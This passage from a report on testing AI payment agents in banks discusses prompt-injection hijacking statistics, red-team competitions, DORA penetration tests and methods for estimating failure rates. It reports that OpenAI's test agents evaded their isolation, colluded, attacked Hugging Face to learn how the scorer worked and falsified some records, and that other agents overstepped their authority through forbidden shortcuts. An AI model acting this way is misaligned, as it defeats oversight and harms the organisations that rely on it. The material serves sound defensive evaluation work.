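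The scripted attacks on the prototype did not adapt between runs, so they tested a weaker adversary than the one in the threat model. The baseline also hides the reducer's thresholds from the scoring agent, although the threat model assumes the adversary knows the governance rules. The variant that discloses the thresholds is closer to the threat model, and attacks succeeded more often against it than against the baseline.

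The threat model leaves out collusion between agents, so any claim based on it covers only a scoring agent that acts alone. Suppose a bank uses a second agent to maintain the source data that the presentation gate checks statements against. If both agents favour the same product, the second can change the data to match the scoring agent's reasons, and those reasons will pass the gate's check.

It also leaves out a compromised source of randomness. The cryptographic commitment shows that the random numbers did not change after the service fixed them, but not that they remained secret. An employee of the service could send them to the agent before it scores. The agent could then simulate the lottery with different scores until its favourite won, and an auditor who checked the numbers against the commitment would find nothing wrong. The claim that the agent cannot predict the draw therefore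 depends on the honesty and security of the service.

The threat model's most awkward exclusion is manipulation of the human principal (the person who makes the final decision), because influence over that person is the paper's subject. The presentation gate addresses one-sided reasons and the order of options, but the threat model excludes corruption of the person and deliberate manipulation by other means, such as a persuasive chat before the list of options appears. A claim based on this threat model can therefore cover the list but not the decision. In the invoice example, it would cover whether the €4,200 payment reached the employee for approval, but not whether a caller posing as the supplier had persuaded her to approve it.

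### Dishonest operators

An operator sets the agent's limits, the list of approvers and the pool of candidates. Santander's threat model prevents the agent from changing the governance rules but does not cover dishonesty by the people who write them.

Suppose a manager wants the bank to buy a friend's fraud-detection software. One variant of Santander's prototype required a risk score of at least 0.95, which eliminated every candidate. The manager could look for a slightly lower minimum that only the friend's product meets. The prototype would still work as designed, and its log would be complete. Because only one option would be shown, the selection risk index would be zero, its best possible value. The controls would make the manager's personal choice look like the result of a neutral procedure.

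An operator could abuse the payment controls in a similar way by raising the approval limit from €1,000 to €5,000 on a Friday evening, paying several invoices from a shell company, and restoring the limit on Monday. A replay of AgentBound's signed receipts would show that every payment complied with the rules in force at the time. The replay can expose faulty software or an altered log, but to catch the operator, somebody has to compare the versions of the rules and ask why the limit changed for one weekend.

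Under a threat model that includes dishonest operators, a configuration change is a consequential action, like a payment. The company can require a second person's approval and record both names. Testers can then use an operator's login to try to move money to a test account without a colleague's help. Two operators working together will still defeat a two-person rule, so the company has to add another control or list collusion among its exclusions.

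### Why a fixed list of attacks understates the risk

Developers train their models to resist known attacks, so testing with an old list of attacks mostly measures how well that training worked. The US government's AI Safety Institute, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), measured the difference between old and new attacks in *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, published in January 2025.

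Its staff used AgentDojo, a public test environment in which an agent works with simulated e-mail, travel, chat and banking tools. In each scenario, the agent has a legitimate task and encounters text meant to divert it to a harmful one. The agent ran on the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was among the models most resistant to such attacks at the time. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time.

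CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks specifically for this model. They developed the attacks on some of the office tasks and tested them on others, so the result would not merely reflect attacks fitted to familiar tasks. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in the travel, chat and banking environments, which they had not been designed for.

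Developers have long since replaced that model, so neither percentage describes an agent that a bank would buy today. The comparison still matters because both measurements were of the same agent. A bank that had used only the existing list would have underestimated the success rate by a factor of seven.

### Success over repeated attempts

A fraudster whose first invoice fails can send another. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, and no attempt affects the others. All k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the probability of at least one success is:

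1 − (1 − p)^k

A control that stops 95% of individual attacks (p = 0.05) has about a 64% chance of failing at least once against someone who sends twenty invoices (k = 20), since 1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 0.64.

| Success rate per attempt | After 20 attempts | After 100 attempts | After 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 9.5% | 39.4% | 99.3% |
| 1% | 18.2% | 63.4% | over 99.9% |
| 5% | 64.2% | 99.4% | over 99.9% |

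The formula overstates the risk if p is an average over attacks of unequal strength. Suppose half of a fraudster's methods succeed 10% of the time and the other half never work. The average is 5%, but a fraudster who picks one method at random and tries it twenty times has only a 44% chance of success, because repeating a useless method does not help.

CAISI measured this effect by repeating attacks for five tasks, which ranged from sending a harmless e-mail to an untrusted recipient to stealing and deleting files and then demanding a ransom. The average success rate rose from 57% on one attempt to 80% over 25 attempts, whereas independent attempts at 57% would have produced almost 100%. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a similar pattern for this 2025 Anthropic model. In a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan, strong attacks succeeded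 4.7% of the time on one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within a hundred. The formula predicts 38% for ten attempts, which is fairly accurate, and 99% for a hundred, which is much too high.

When an attacker learns between attempts, the formula errs in the other direction and gives too low a probability. If the success rate starts at 1% and rises by one percentage point with each attempt, the chance of at least one success in twenty is about 90%. Using the initial 1% throughout would give 18%. Since the two errors can be large and are in opposite directions, testers have to measure success over many attempts directly, with attackers who are free to change their methods.

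A company can also try to reduce k, as Agent Control Protocol does when it blocks an agent after repeated denials. But a failed injection often produces no denial. If the language model ignores the hidden text in an invoice, it pays the correct supplier and the enforcement point has nothing to count. To notice repeated attempts, the company would have to search incoming invoices for planted instructions.

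### What the large public competitions found

Gray Swan runs competitions in which members of the public win prizes for making AI agents do harmful things in simulated settings. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports the results of one held in March and April 2025. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a later one, limited to instructions that attackers plant in material the agent reads.

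| | *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* | Dziemian and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Length and prizes | One month, $171,800 | Three weeks, $40,000 |
| Language models | 22 | 13 |
| Scenarios | 44 | 41 |
| Attack route | Chat messages and planted text | Planted text |
| Success | The agent breaks its policy | In most scenarios, the agent takes the harmful action and its answer conceals this |
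| Attempts | About 1.8 million | 271,588 |
| Successful attacks | Over 62,000 | 8,648 |

Participants broke every model in both competitions. In 2025, planted text succeeded 27.1% of the time on average, compared with 5.7% for chat messages. For forbidden actions, such as an unauthorised purchase, the rates were 36.8% and 4.2%. A company that tests its invoice agent only through the chat window would therefore miss what is probably the more dangerous route.

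The organisers of the 2025 competition later ran a selection of its successful attacks against 19 models. One query caused a violation in 20% to 60% of the scenarios, depending on the model. With ten queries, most models committed violations in nearly all the scenarios.

In the later competition, attack success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Although Opus 4.5 had a low average, participants broke it at least once in 13 of 37 scenarios. Successes also grew roughly in proportion to attempts, so the attackers had not run out of methods when the competition ended.

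These percentages depend heavily on what the researchers counted. Dziemian and colleagues divide successes by all attempts, which gives about 3.2% across all models. But participants asked for a verdict on only 67,634 attempts, and 12.8% of those succeeded. The 2025 figures vary in a similar way. Dividing successes by attempts gives about 3.4%, while the paper's own average of 12.7% is based on sessions.

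The definition of a successful attack matters just as much. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, but its published rate is 8.5% because its answer also met the concealment criteria in only about half of those cases. The same calculation for Opus 4.5 suggests that it took the harmful action in about 2% of attempts, four times its published rate. A claim about unauthorised transfers should use the higher figure, because the money has left the account even if an honest answer might help the company recall it.

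Dziemian and colleagues describe their rates as an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are within a single turn, because participants saw the whole conversation and knew exactly which action they had to make the agent take. Real attackers usually know less, but they may have a larger budget. A fraudster who hopes to divert €2 million can spend far more than the competition's prize fund and keep trying for longer than three weeks.

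Skill was also very unevenly distributed. One participant wrote the most widely effective group of attacks, 63 almost identical texts that worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. One exceptional tester may therefore reveal more than twenty average testers would, and reporting only the number of attempts omits skill, which is a large part of the attackers' resources.

The 44 attacks that had succeeded against Opus 4.5 also worked on other models 44% to 81% of the time, depending on the model. None of the attacks collected from Alibaba's much weaker Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5. The researchers published 95 attacks that had worked on Qwen but not on any closed-source model. A bank that tested a closed-source model with this public list would measure an attack success rate near zero, because the researchers had left out attacks that worked on such models.

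CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* recommends competitions because participants keep inventing attacks as models learn to resist the old ones. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes further rounds through August 2026 and a three-week public bounty for attacks on the software that runs commercial agents.

Newer models resist planted text better, at least in their developers' published results. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attackers given up to 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Anthropic's Opus 5 and 5.5% of the time against Opus 4.8. No attack worked in 129 browser scenarios. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), OpenAI measured success rates of about 0.05% for direct attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol and 3.77%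 for indirect ones. The two companies used different tests and attackers, so these figures can't be used to rank their models.

The software developer Willison (2026) discusses an assistant running on Opus 4.6 that withstood 6,000 attempts to extract a secret by e-mail. He takes this as a sign that training against injection works, but still advises against systems in which a successful injection could cause irreversible damage. This supports enforcing a payment agent's limit and account check outside the model, even if the model almost never fails.

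### When supposedly isolated agents cooperated

Santander's threat model excludes collusion between agents. OpenAI made a similar assumption in July 2026 when it ran ExploitGym, a test in which agents try to exploit known software vulnerabilities. It started tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from one another. The isolation failed, as METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, describes in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

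Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible, and agents that received them looked for ways to cheat. They noticed that all agents installed software packages from the same internal repository, which did not keep its users' activity separate. One agent used the repository to leave messages for others. Between 8 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, an online platform for AI models and datasets, apparently to find out how the test's automated scorer worked.

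The argument for isolation rested on the premise that an agent in its own sandbox (a closed-off computing environment) could not reach the others. The shared repository made that premise false. The agents needed only the basic permission to install packages, so a review of each agent's permissions would have found nothing unusual. Finding the problem required listing the services that the agents shared and checking whether one agent could leave information there for another.

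A repair restored the isolation only briefly. OpenAI's timeline shows that by 8 July the company had rebuilt the repository after an outage, revoked the agents' credentials and tightened access. The same day, agents regained internet access and rebuilt a message board by another method. An adaptive adversary changes methods in this way, and a tester who only repeated the earlier attack after the repair would have missed the new one.

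OpenAI did not learn that its agents had breached Hugging Face until a week after it happened, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) quotes the company admitting that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. METR found that agents had falsified parts of roughly 7% of the activity records it evaluated, though only on a small scale. An auditor who relies on an agent's log therefore needs evidence that the agent cannot alter it.

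OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* claims that the guardrails in OpenAI's commercial products would have detected the incident. METR did not see the report before publication and did not check its claims. OpenAI plans stronger network protection, regular automated security tests and more monitoring.

A bank should not use these numbers to estimate how often payment agents would conspire, because OpenAI's agents were carrying out a hacking test and some ran on an unusually persistent internal model. But payment agents may also share services, such as a supplier database with a notes field, a ticket system or a common memory. Testers can place a harmless marked message within reach of one agent and check whether another can retrieve it. If it can, the bank has to treat the agents as a single attacker, because they can share what they learn and their attempts are no longer independent.

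### Threat-led penetration tests under DORA

Financial supervisors already use a form of evidence that starts from a realistic adversary. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires financial firms selected by the authorities to undergo a threat-led penetration test, normally at least every three years. TIBER-EU, a framework that the European Central Bank and national central banks introduced in 2018 and later aligned with DORA, explains how to run one. For a bank, the test works roughly like this:

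1. The authority notifies the bank, which appoints a small control team to manage the test. The staff who defend the bank's systems do not know about it.
2. The control team chooses critical functions, such as payments, and sets targets for the attackers. The authority approves the scope.
3. A threat intelligence provider investigates who might attack this particular bank and how. The control team selects at least three scenarios based largely on this work.
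4. The testers, known as the red team, attack live systems for at least twelve weeks. If they get stuck, the control team may give them a "leg-up", such as a login, so that they can test the defences further inside.
5. The testers and the defenders write separate reports, then replay the attack together and discuss what the defenders missed.
6. The bank produces a plan to fix the weaknesses. The authority confirms in writing that the test met the legal requirements, but does not certify that the bank is secure.

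Some banks may use their own staff as testers under certain conditions, though they must hire outside testers for every third test. The largest banks, which the European Central Bank supervises directly, must always hire outside testers.

This procedure defines the attacker's goal, knowledge and access for a specific bank, and gives skilled people time to adapt. It also tests whether employees notice an attack without warning. A bank could include the invoice agent by setting the target of moving €4,200 to an account the red team controls, with text planted in an invoice as one of the routes.

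### What has to change for agents

A penetration test usually aims to show that an attack route exists. If testers reach the payment system once through a badly configured server, they can probably do so again until somebody fixes it. But a language model may ignore a planted instruction nine times and follow it the tenth. Testers of an agent therefore have to repeat both successful and failed attacks and record every attempt. Twelve weeks of stealthy work on live systems may not allow this. They could search for routes on the live system and measure success rates on an identical copy with simulated money.

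Tests of agents need an equivalent of the leg-up. If the testers cannot hijack the language model in the available time, the control team can replace it with one that follows the testers' instructions. The testers can then find out whether the enforcement point, the account check and the employee stop a fully compromised agent. The result also depends less on the particular model, because an enforcement point that stops a hostile agent should still do so after the next model update.

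Three years between tests is too long when a bank may replace its language model several times a year. Repeating the full test after every update would be expensive. A smaller test could follow each change of model, tool or permission, while the full test continues to cover staff and the surrounding systems.

The threat intelligence behind test scenarios usually describes criminals and hostile states. For agents, it should also describe a dishonest operator, an agent that pursues its task by forbidden means, and several agents that exchange information. The suppliers of the language model and the agent software must agree to the test, since a model supplier might otherwise mistake the red team for real criminals and block the team's account. DORA already requires banks to arrange for technology suppliers within the scope of a test to take part, and it allows several banks to test a shared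 supplier together.

Cleaning up may also be harder than deleting a file testers left on a server, because an agent may have copied planted text into its memory or passed it to another agent. The control team needs a way to trace and remove these copies before it ends the test.

### What a test report has to disclose

Developers publish very different amounts of information about attacks on their models. A VentureBeat comparison found that Anthropic reported results for Opus 4.8 at several attempt counts, up to 200 in some tests, while OpenAI gave a single score for GPT-5.5. Google published no injection test for the Gemini models in the comparison. A bank cannot use a single score to work out the risk from repeated attacks, and it cannot directly apply even a detailed model report to an agent with different tools and permissions.

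A report on the invoice agent would need to disclose at least:

- the exact version of the language model, instructions, tools and rules, and which safeguards were active
- the attackers' goal, and who or what decided whether an attack had achieved it
- what the attackers knew and could access, including any leg-up
- their number, skill and pay, the time they had, and whether they could change their methods after each result
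- where any ready-made attacks came from, and whether the developer had already trained the model on them
- the number of attempts and successes in each scenario, with every failed attempt included, and the success rate after repeated attempts
- everything the testers assumed to be safe or had no permission to attack
- which weaknesses the company repaired, and whether the testers then tried new attacks as well as the old ones.

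"Twelve of 600 attempts succeeded" may describe twelve different weaknesses or one weakness exploited twelve times. It may also combine 500 attempts on harmless e-mails with 100 on payments. If all twelve successes were on payments, a 12% success rate for payments would appear as 2% overall. With counts for each scenario, a risk committee can distinguish between these cases.

The report also has to explain who controlled the test. METR's report on the Hugging Face incident is unusually open about this. METR states that OpenAI set the period under investigation, and that three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices and received about 1,300 activity records. METR took no payment but used free computing credits worth roughly $400,000. OpenAI could remove confidential information, but METR states that nothing important to its conclusions was missing, except where the report notes otherwise.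 METR also admits that it relied heavily on often unreliable AI agents to analyse the records, and that its wish to keep companies willing to invite investigators influenced some drafting and redaction decisions.

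## How many runs and deployments make a failure rate credible?

If twelve of 600 attacks succeed, the measured success rate is 2%, but another 600 attacks under the same conditions would probably give a slightly different figure. A risk committee needs to know how far the measured rate may be from the true one, and whether the rate applies to other tasks, other deployments and later versions of the agent. More runs reduce the margin of error, but they may reveal little about conditions that were not tested. Past rates also do not predict how often an adaptive attacker will succeed, so the calculations below apply to ordinary errors and fixed attacks.

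### The run counts behind Santander's percentages

De la Chica Rodriguez and Vera Díaz do not state how many runs they carried out, but their published rates suggest 90 per configuration, 75 of them with an attack. In each of the three settings, attack success rates for most configurations are multiples of 0.04, or 1/25. Five tasks and five attacks make 25 combinations, so the researchers apparently ran each attack once on each task. The share of blocked runs changes in steps of 1/30, which fits the same 25 runs plus five without an attack per setting.

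The variant that combines several kinds of stress does not fit this pattern, and the two variants that blocked everything do not reveal their run counts. For the rest, the inferred counts reproduce the published averages:

| Configuration | Successful attacks (inferred) | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All controls on | 34 of 75 | 45.3% | 35% to 57% |
| No limit on the spread of scores | 37 of 75 | 49.3% | 38% to 60% |
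| No diversity categories | 43 of 75 | 57.3% | 46% to 68% |
| Random numbers disclosed to the agent | 34 of 75 | 45.3% | 35% to 57% |

The last column uses Wilson's method, which works well for small samples. With a measured rate p̂, n runs and z = 1.96, the interval is:

[p̂ + z²/(2n) ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n)

If the researchers repeated the whole experiment many times, about 95% of such intervals would contain the true rate, provided the runs were independent.

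Removing the diversity categories raised attack success by 12 percentage points. If both configurations had the same true rate, a difference at least this large would occur about 14% of the time. The corresponding figure for the limit on the spread of scores is about 62%. By the usual 5% standard, neither result shows that the control made a difference.

Disclosing the random numbers left the total unchanged, but the 95% interval for the change runs from a 16-point decrease to a 16-point increase. The totals therefore neither support the paper's claim of greater vulnerability nor rule it out.

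These comparisons ignore the fact that 30 of the 75 runs had the same result whichever of these controls was on, since variance inflation apparently succeeded on every task and the ordering attack on none. Among the other 45, successes rose from 19 to 28 without the diversity categories, a difference that chance would produce about 6% of the time. But this is the largest of eight differences from the baseline, and at least one of eight is fairly likely to look large by chance.

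A better test would compare results task by task, since every configuration faced the same tasks and attacks. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) uses McNemar's test, which counts only the tasks whose result changed between two settings. Suppose that removing the categories turned nine failed attacks into successes and changed nothing else. If changes in either direction were equally likely, a split this uneven would occur only 0.4% of the time. If removing them instead turned 20 failures into successes and 11 successes into failures, the net change would still be nine, but a split at least this uneven would occur about 15% of the time. The averages fit both cases, but Santander's logs of individual runs could show which is closer to what happened.

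A new experiment would have to be much larger. To distinguish rates p₁ and p₂ at the 5% level with 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, each configuration needs about this many independent runs:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Distinguishing 45.3% from 49.3% requires an n of about 2,400, more than 30 times the number the study appears to have used. Distinguishing 45.3% from 57.3% requires only about 270. Repeating the same fifteen tasks would not fully meet this requirement, because repeated runs of one task are not independent.

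### When no run fails

A bank will usually want to show that failures are rare, and its test may produce none. If the true failure rate is p, the probability of no failure in n independent runs is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%. This limit is roughly 3/n, an approximation statisticians call the rule of three.

In Santander's baseline, the ordering attack apparently failed in all 15 runs. The exact upper limit on its success rate is 18%, so these runs alone cannot show that the attack almost never works.

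| Claim, at 95% confidence | Independent runs needed, all without failure |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 1 failure in 100 | 299 |
| Fewer than 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| Fewer than 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |
| Fewer than 1 in 1,000,000 | about 3 million |

If one run fails, it takes about 4,740 runs instead of 2,995 to support the claim of fewer than 1 failure in 1,000 runs. The bank has to choose the number of runs and the permitted number of failures before it starts. Otherwise it could repeat the test until it passes. An agent with a true failure rate of exactly 1 in 1,000 has a 5% chance of completing 2,995 runs without failure, but about a 40% chance of doing so at least once in ten attempts.

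The calculation also assumes that the scoring is correct, which is often doubtful. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks in a customer-service test because other researchers had found errors in the other 24. If the program that scores a payment test misses one wrong account number in five, even 2,995 runs with no recorded failures do not support a failure-rate limit of 1 in 1,000.

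### Repeated runs of the same task

If an agent misreads an invoice because the supplier prints the account number in an unusual place, it will probably misread the same invoice again. Ten runs on this invoice therefore provide much less information than one run on each of ten different invoices.

Cao, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents*, measured this kind of repetition. They gave 13 language models tasks that an agent could complete within its authority or by a tempting but forbidden shortcut, with no attacker involved. For example, an agent asked to draft an e-mail might search a manager's mailbox for useful background. The researchers compared the share of tasks on which a model ever exceeded its authority with the share of all its runs in which it did. The closer the two shares are, the more often the same tasks fail again. The researchers describe the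 overreach as persistent. Each model's overall rate had a standard deviation below two percentage points between repetitions. A bank that saw only these steady averages might overestimate its evidence, because an average also stays steady when the same tasks keep failing.

Programming tests show a similar pattern. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran agents ten times on each of 500 software problems. One agent solved 34.4% of the problems on a single attempt. If every problem had been equally hard for it, then over five attempts it would have solved 0.5% of them every time (0.344⁵) and 88% at least once. The actual figures were 15.5% and 52.9%, because the agent solved some problems nearly every time and others almost never.

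Statisticians measure such clustering by the intraclass correlation, ρ, which is the share of the variation in results that comes from differences between tasks. If each task has m runs, the design effect is:

1 + (m − 1)ρ

The effective sample size is the total number of runs divided by the design effect. It estimates how many independent runs would provide the same information. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) reports correlations from 0.304 to 0.774 on GAIA, a set of questions that require reasoning and tools. Suppose the bank runs 100 different invoices 30 times each, and the correlation, ρ, is 0.5. The design effect is 1 + 29 × 0.5 = 15.5, so the 3,000 runs provide about as much information as 194 independent runs. If none fails, the upper limit on the failure rate is roughly 1.5%, compared with 0.1% if all 3,000 runs were independent.

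A test with no failures can't be used to estimate ρ, because there is no pattern of failures to examine. The bank would have to estimate the correlation from other tests or assume the worst case, ρ = 1, in which 3,000 runs count as only 100.

Mustahsan and colleagues describe a correlation of at least 0.75 as "good reliability", because the agent then behaves consistently on each task. But a high correlation also makes repeated runs less informative. A simple formula for the standard error in their paper treats all runs as independent, which would make the estimate in the invoice example look almost four times as precise as it is.

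A more careful formula in the same paper shows how to use a limited budget. With n tasks and T runs of each, the variance of the average is:

σ_b²/n + σ_w²/(nT)

Here σ_b² is the variance between tasks and σ_w² is the variance between runs of the same task. More runs per task reduce only the second term, whereas more tasks reduce both. If σ_b² is five times σ_w², 100 tasks with four runs each give a standard error 68% lower than ten tasks with 40 runs each, although both use 400 runs. A bank should therefore collect as many different invoices as possible and add just enough repeats to measure how consistent the agent is.

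### How consistent are current agents?

Bjarnason and colleagues collected 60,000 runs with three models and two sets of agent software. The same agent's score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which run they looked at. An apparent improvement of two or three points after an update may therefore be chance. Scores still varied when they set the temperature to zero, which is meant to minimize randomness in how a model chooses its words. Small numerical differences in how servers process requests can change an early word, and the agent may then take completely different steps.

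Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, running each task five times. They calculated outcome consistency for each task as (2p̂ − 1)², where p̂ is the agent's success rate on that task. Five successes in five runs score 1, four score 0.36 and three score 0.04. Five failures also score 1, so a high score does not show that the agent can complete the task.

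The measure slightly overstates the consistency of unpredictable agents. An agent with an even chance of success on each run should score zero, but its expected score over five runs is 0.2, because its share of successes varies by chance and the formula counts any departure from one half as consistency. Even so, outcome consistency remained low across the models tested. Rabanser and colleagues combined outcome consistency with robustness and predictability and found only small gains over 24 months, although accuracy improved much more. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

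In the same study, many models were sensitive to harmless changes in the wording of an instruction, so a test with one fixed prompt covers little of what staff may write. The most common violation in the customer-service tasks was a wrong charge or refund. The most recent models broke far fewer rules overall, and serious violations were rare, but 26 tasks are too few to establish whether such violations occur once in a thousand payments or once in a hundred thousand.

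Testers should also spread runs over time. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) compared chatbots' answers over several weeks. Every model's answers differed more between consecutive days than within the same day. After the first day, the differences grew slowly or not at all. The chatbots could search the web and the study took place shortly before an election, so changes in the news may explain part of this. An agent that pays invoices may vary less, but a bank cannot measure variation between days if it completes all its runs in one afternoon.

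### Very low failure rates

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) describes the limits of this kind of testing for software whose failure could kill people, such as flight controls. To show that a system fails less than once in a billion hours, testers would need to run it for about three billion hours without a failure, which would take a thousand computers running continuously more than 300 years.

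*Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) shows that, for an assessor with no prior opinion about the failure rate, a system that has worked for t hours without failing has only about a one-half probability of working for another t hours. Similarly, after 2,995 payments without an error, the assessor could give only about even odds that the next 2,995 will also be error-free.

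In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) used the US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles as a benchmark for self-driving cars. To show with 95% confidence that its cars' death rate is no higher, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about twelve and a half years, and engineers would surely change the software in that time.

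A bank can test an agent much faster with simulated payments. It may be able to afford three million runs, but it would have difficulty obtaining that many realistic, distinct invoices. Copying a few thousand invoices and changing the names or amounts would mostly produce clusters of similar tasks.

One reply to these arguments is that assessors already know something about the failure rate before testing. Bayesian methods combine test results with this earlier belief, called a prior. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) warns that the choice of prior strongly affects the conclusion when a test has few or no failures. Conservative Bayesian inference is meant to reduce this problem by asking the assessor for only a partial belief, such as "I am 90% confident that the failure rate is at most 1 in 10,000". Of all the priors that fit this statement,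 the method uses the one that gives the least confidence after the test.

Let θ be the assessor's initial confidence that the failure rate is at most ε. The bank wants to claim that it is at most p, where p is larger than ε. After n clean runs, the worst prior places all the favourable belief at exactly ε and the rest just above p. The confidence in the claim is then at least:

θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − p)^n]

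With ε = 1 in 10,000, p = 1 in 1,000 and a target of 95% confidence, the number of clean runs depends heavily on θ:

| Initial confidence that the rate is at most 1 in 10,000 | Clean runs needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 3,270 |
| 80% | 1,731 |
| 90% | 830 |
| 95% | 0 |

An assessor who starts with 95% confidence needs no test, so the bank must justify its prior before testing. With an initial confidence of 50%, the Bayesian method requires more runs than the rule of three. In the Bayesian calculation, "95%" is the assessor's degree of belief in the claim, whereas under the rule of three, it means only that an agent with a failure rate above the limit would have had less than a 5% chance of passing the test.

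*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) reports that fairly high initial confidence could reduce the required road testing to a feasible level. In a payment system, a formal proof and independent code review of a small enforcement point might justify such confidence. Such confidence would be much harder to justify for a language model whose developer has not disclosed its training data.

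If one run fails, the worst-case confidence from this simple version of the method drops to zero unless the assessor can also justify a lower limit on the failure rate. This happens because the assessor's statement allows for an agent that never fails, and the failure rules that out. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) extends the method to tests that include failures, because AI systems fail in operation. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, address clustering by adding a second unknown, the probability that a run fails when the previous one has failed.

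Rabanser and colleagues argue that classical failure rates require a clear definition of failure, a known mix of tasks and stated operating conditions, and that a general-purpose agent has none of these. For the invoice agent, the bank can provide all three. It can define failure as "money reached an account that the supplier does not own", sample invoices from its own records, and specify the software and permissions. The resulting failure rate covers much less than a rate for a general-purpose agent would, but it has a clear meaning.

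### From runs to deployments

These calculations may still apply to only one installation. Another office may use the same language model with other suppliers, languages, invoice formats and approval rules, so its failure rate could be quite different.

A random-effects model treats the tested deployments as a sample from a larger group. It usually works with log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), which can take any value while p stays between 0 and 1. For deployment i, the model is:

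ln(pᵢ/(1 − pᵢ)) = μ + uᵢ

Here μ describes a typical deployment and uᵢ is the difference between deployment i and the typical one. The differences follow a normal distribution with standard deviation τ.

A hypothetical agent with μ = −5 and τ = 1 has a typical failure rate of 1/(1 + e⁵), or 0.67%. But the middle 95% of deployments have log-odds between −6.96 and −3.04, so their rates range from about 0.1% to 4.6%. A few bad deployments raise the average rate to about 1.1%, and roughly a third of deployments fail more than 1% of the time. A supplier could accurately advertise the typical rate of 0.67% while one of its customers experiences 4%.

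A million runs in one deployment would measure that deployment's rate very precisely, but would provide no information about τ. The following table assumes that the bank knows the exact rate in each tested deployment, and that these rates happen to give estimates of −5 and 1:

| Deployments tested | 95% prediction interval for a new deployment |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.005% to 49% |
| 5 | 0.03% to 12% |
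| 10 | 0.06% to 6.7% |
| 20 | 0.08% to 5.4% |
| Enough to know μ and τ exactly | 0.1% to 4.6% |

With three deployments, the prediction for a new one is almost useless. With twenty, most of the remaining uncertainty comes from real differences between deployments, so the bank would learn little from further testing elsewhere and would have to test the new deployment itself. Santander's fraud, payments and business review tasks do not count as three deployments, because the researchers ran them on the same prototype with the same small pool of candidates.

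Epic, a hospital software supplier, sold a model that warns doctors about sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The model performed worse at the University of Michigan than Epic had reported. Wong and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, tested it on about 38,000 hospital stays there. They measured how often the model gave a patient with sepsis a higher score than one without it, where a value of 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Epic had reported values between 0.76 and 0.83, but the researchers found 0.63. At the alert threshold they examined, the model missed 67% of patients with sepsis, even though it raised alerts for 18% of all patients.

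Different definitions of sepsis may explain part of the gap. The Michigan result also covers only one health system, so it does not establish how well the model works elsewhere. But a hospital relying on the supplier's figure would have expected much better warnings than the model gave at Michigan. A bank that buys an agent faces the same risk, so it needs to run its own test.

Deployments may also fail together, which the simple random-effects model does not allow for. Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026) note in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* that many banks build agents on a shared internal platform. An overly broad permission template could then affect every agent at once. Twenty deployments on one platform therefore provide less independent evidence than twenty on separate systems. The paper is a working draft, and its first author, Mike Hsu, is a former Acting Comptroller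 of the Currency.

### Drift and model updates

An agent's failure rate may change even if the bank alters nothing. *Agent Drift* (2026) reports detectable drift after a median of 73 interactions, but the figure comes from a simulation, not from agents in use. Marín and Chaudhary cite it in a passage headed "Anchoring to observed data" to support their claim that agents become unsafe within hundreds of operations. A bank should not use the figure to decide how often to retest.

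Measurements of real models are more informative, but few of them involve agents. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a study that tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same model name. By the second test, the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. A supplier can update the model behind a name without changing the name, so recording the name does not identify which version was tested.

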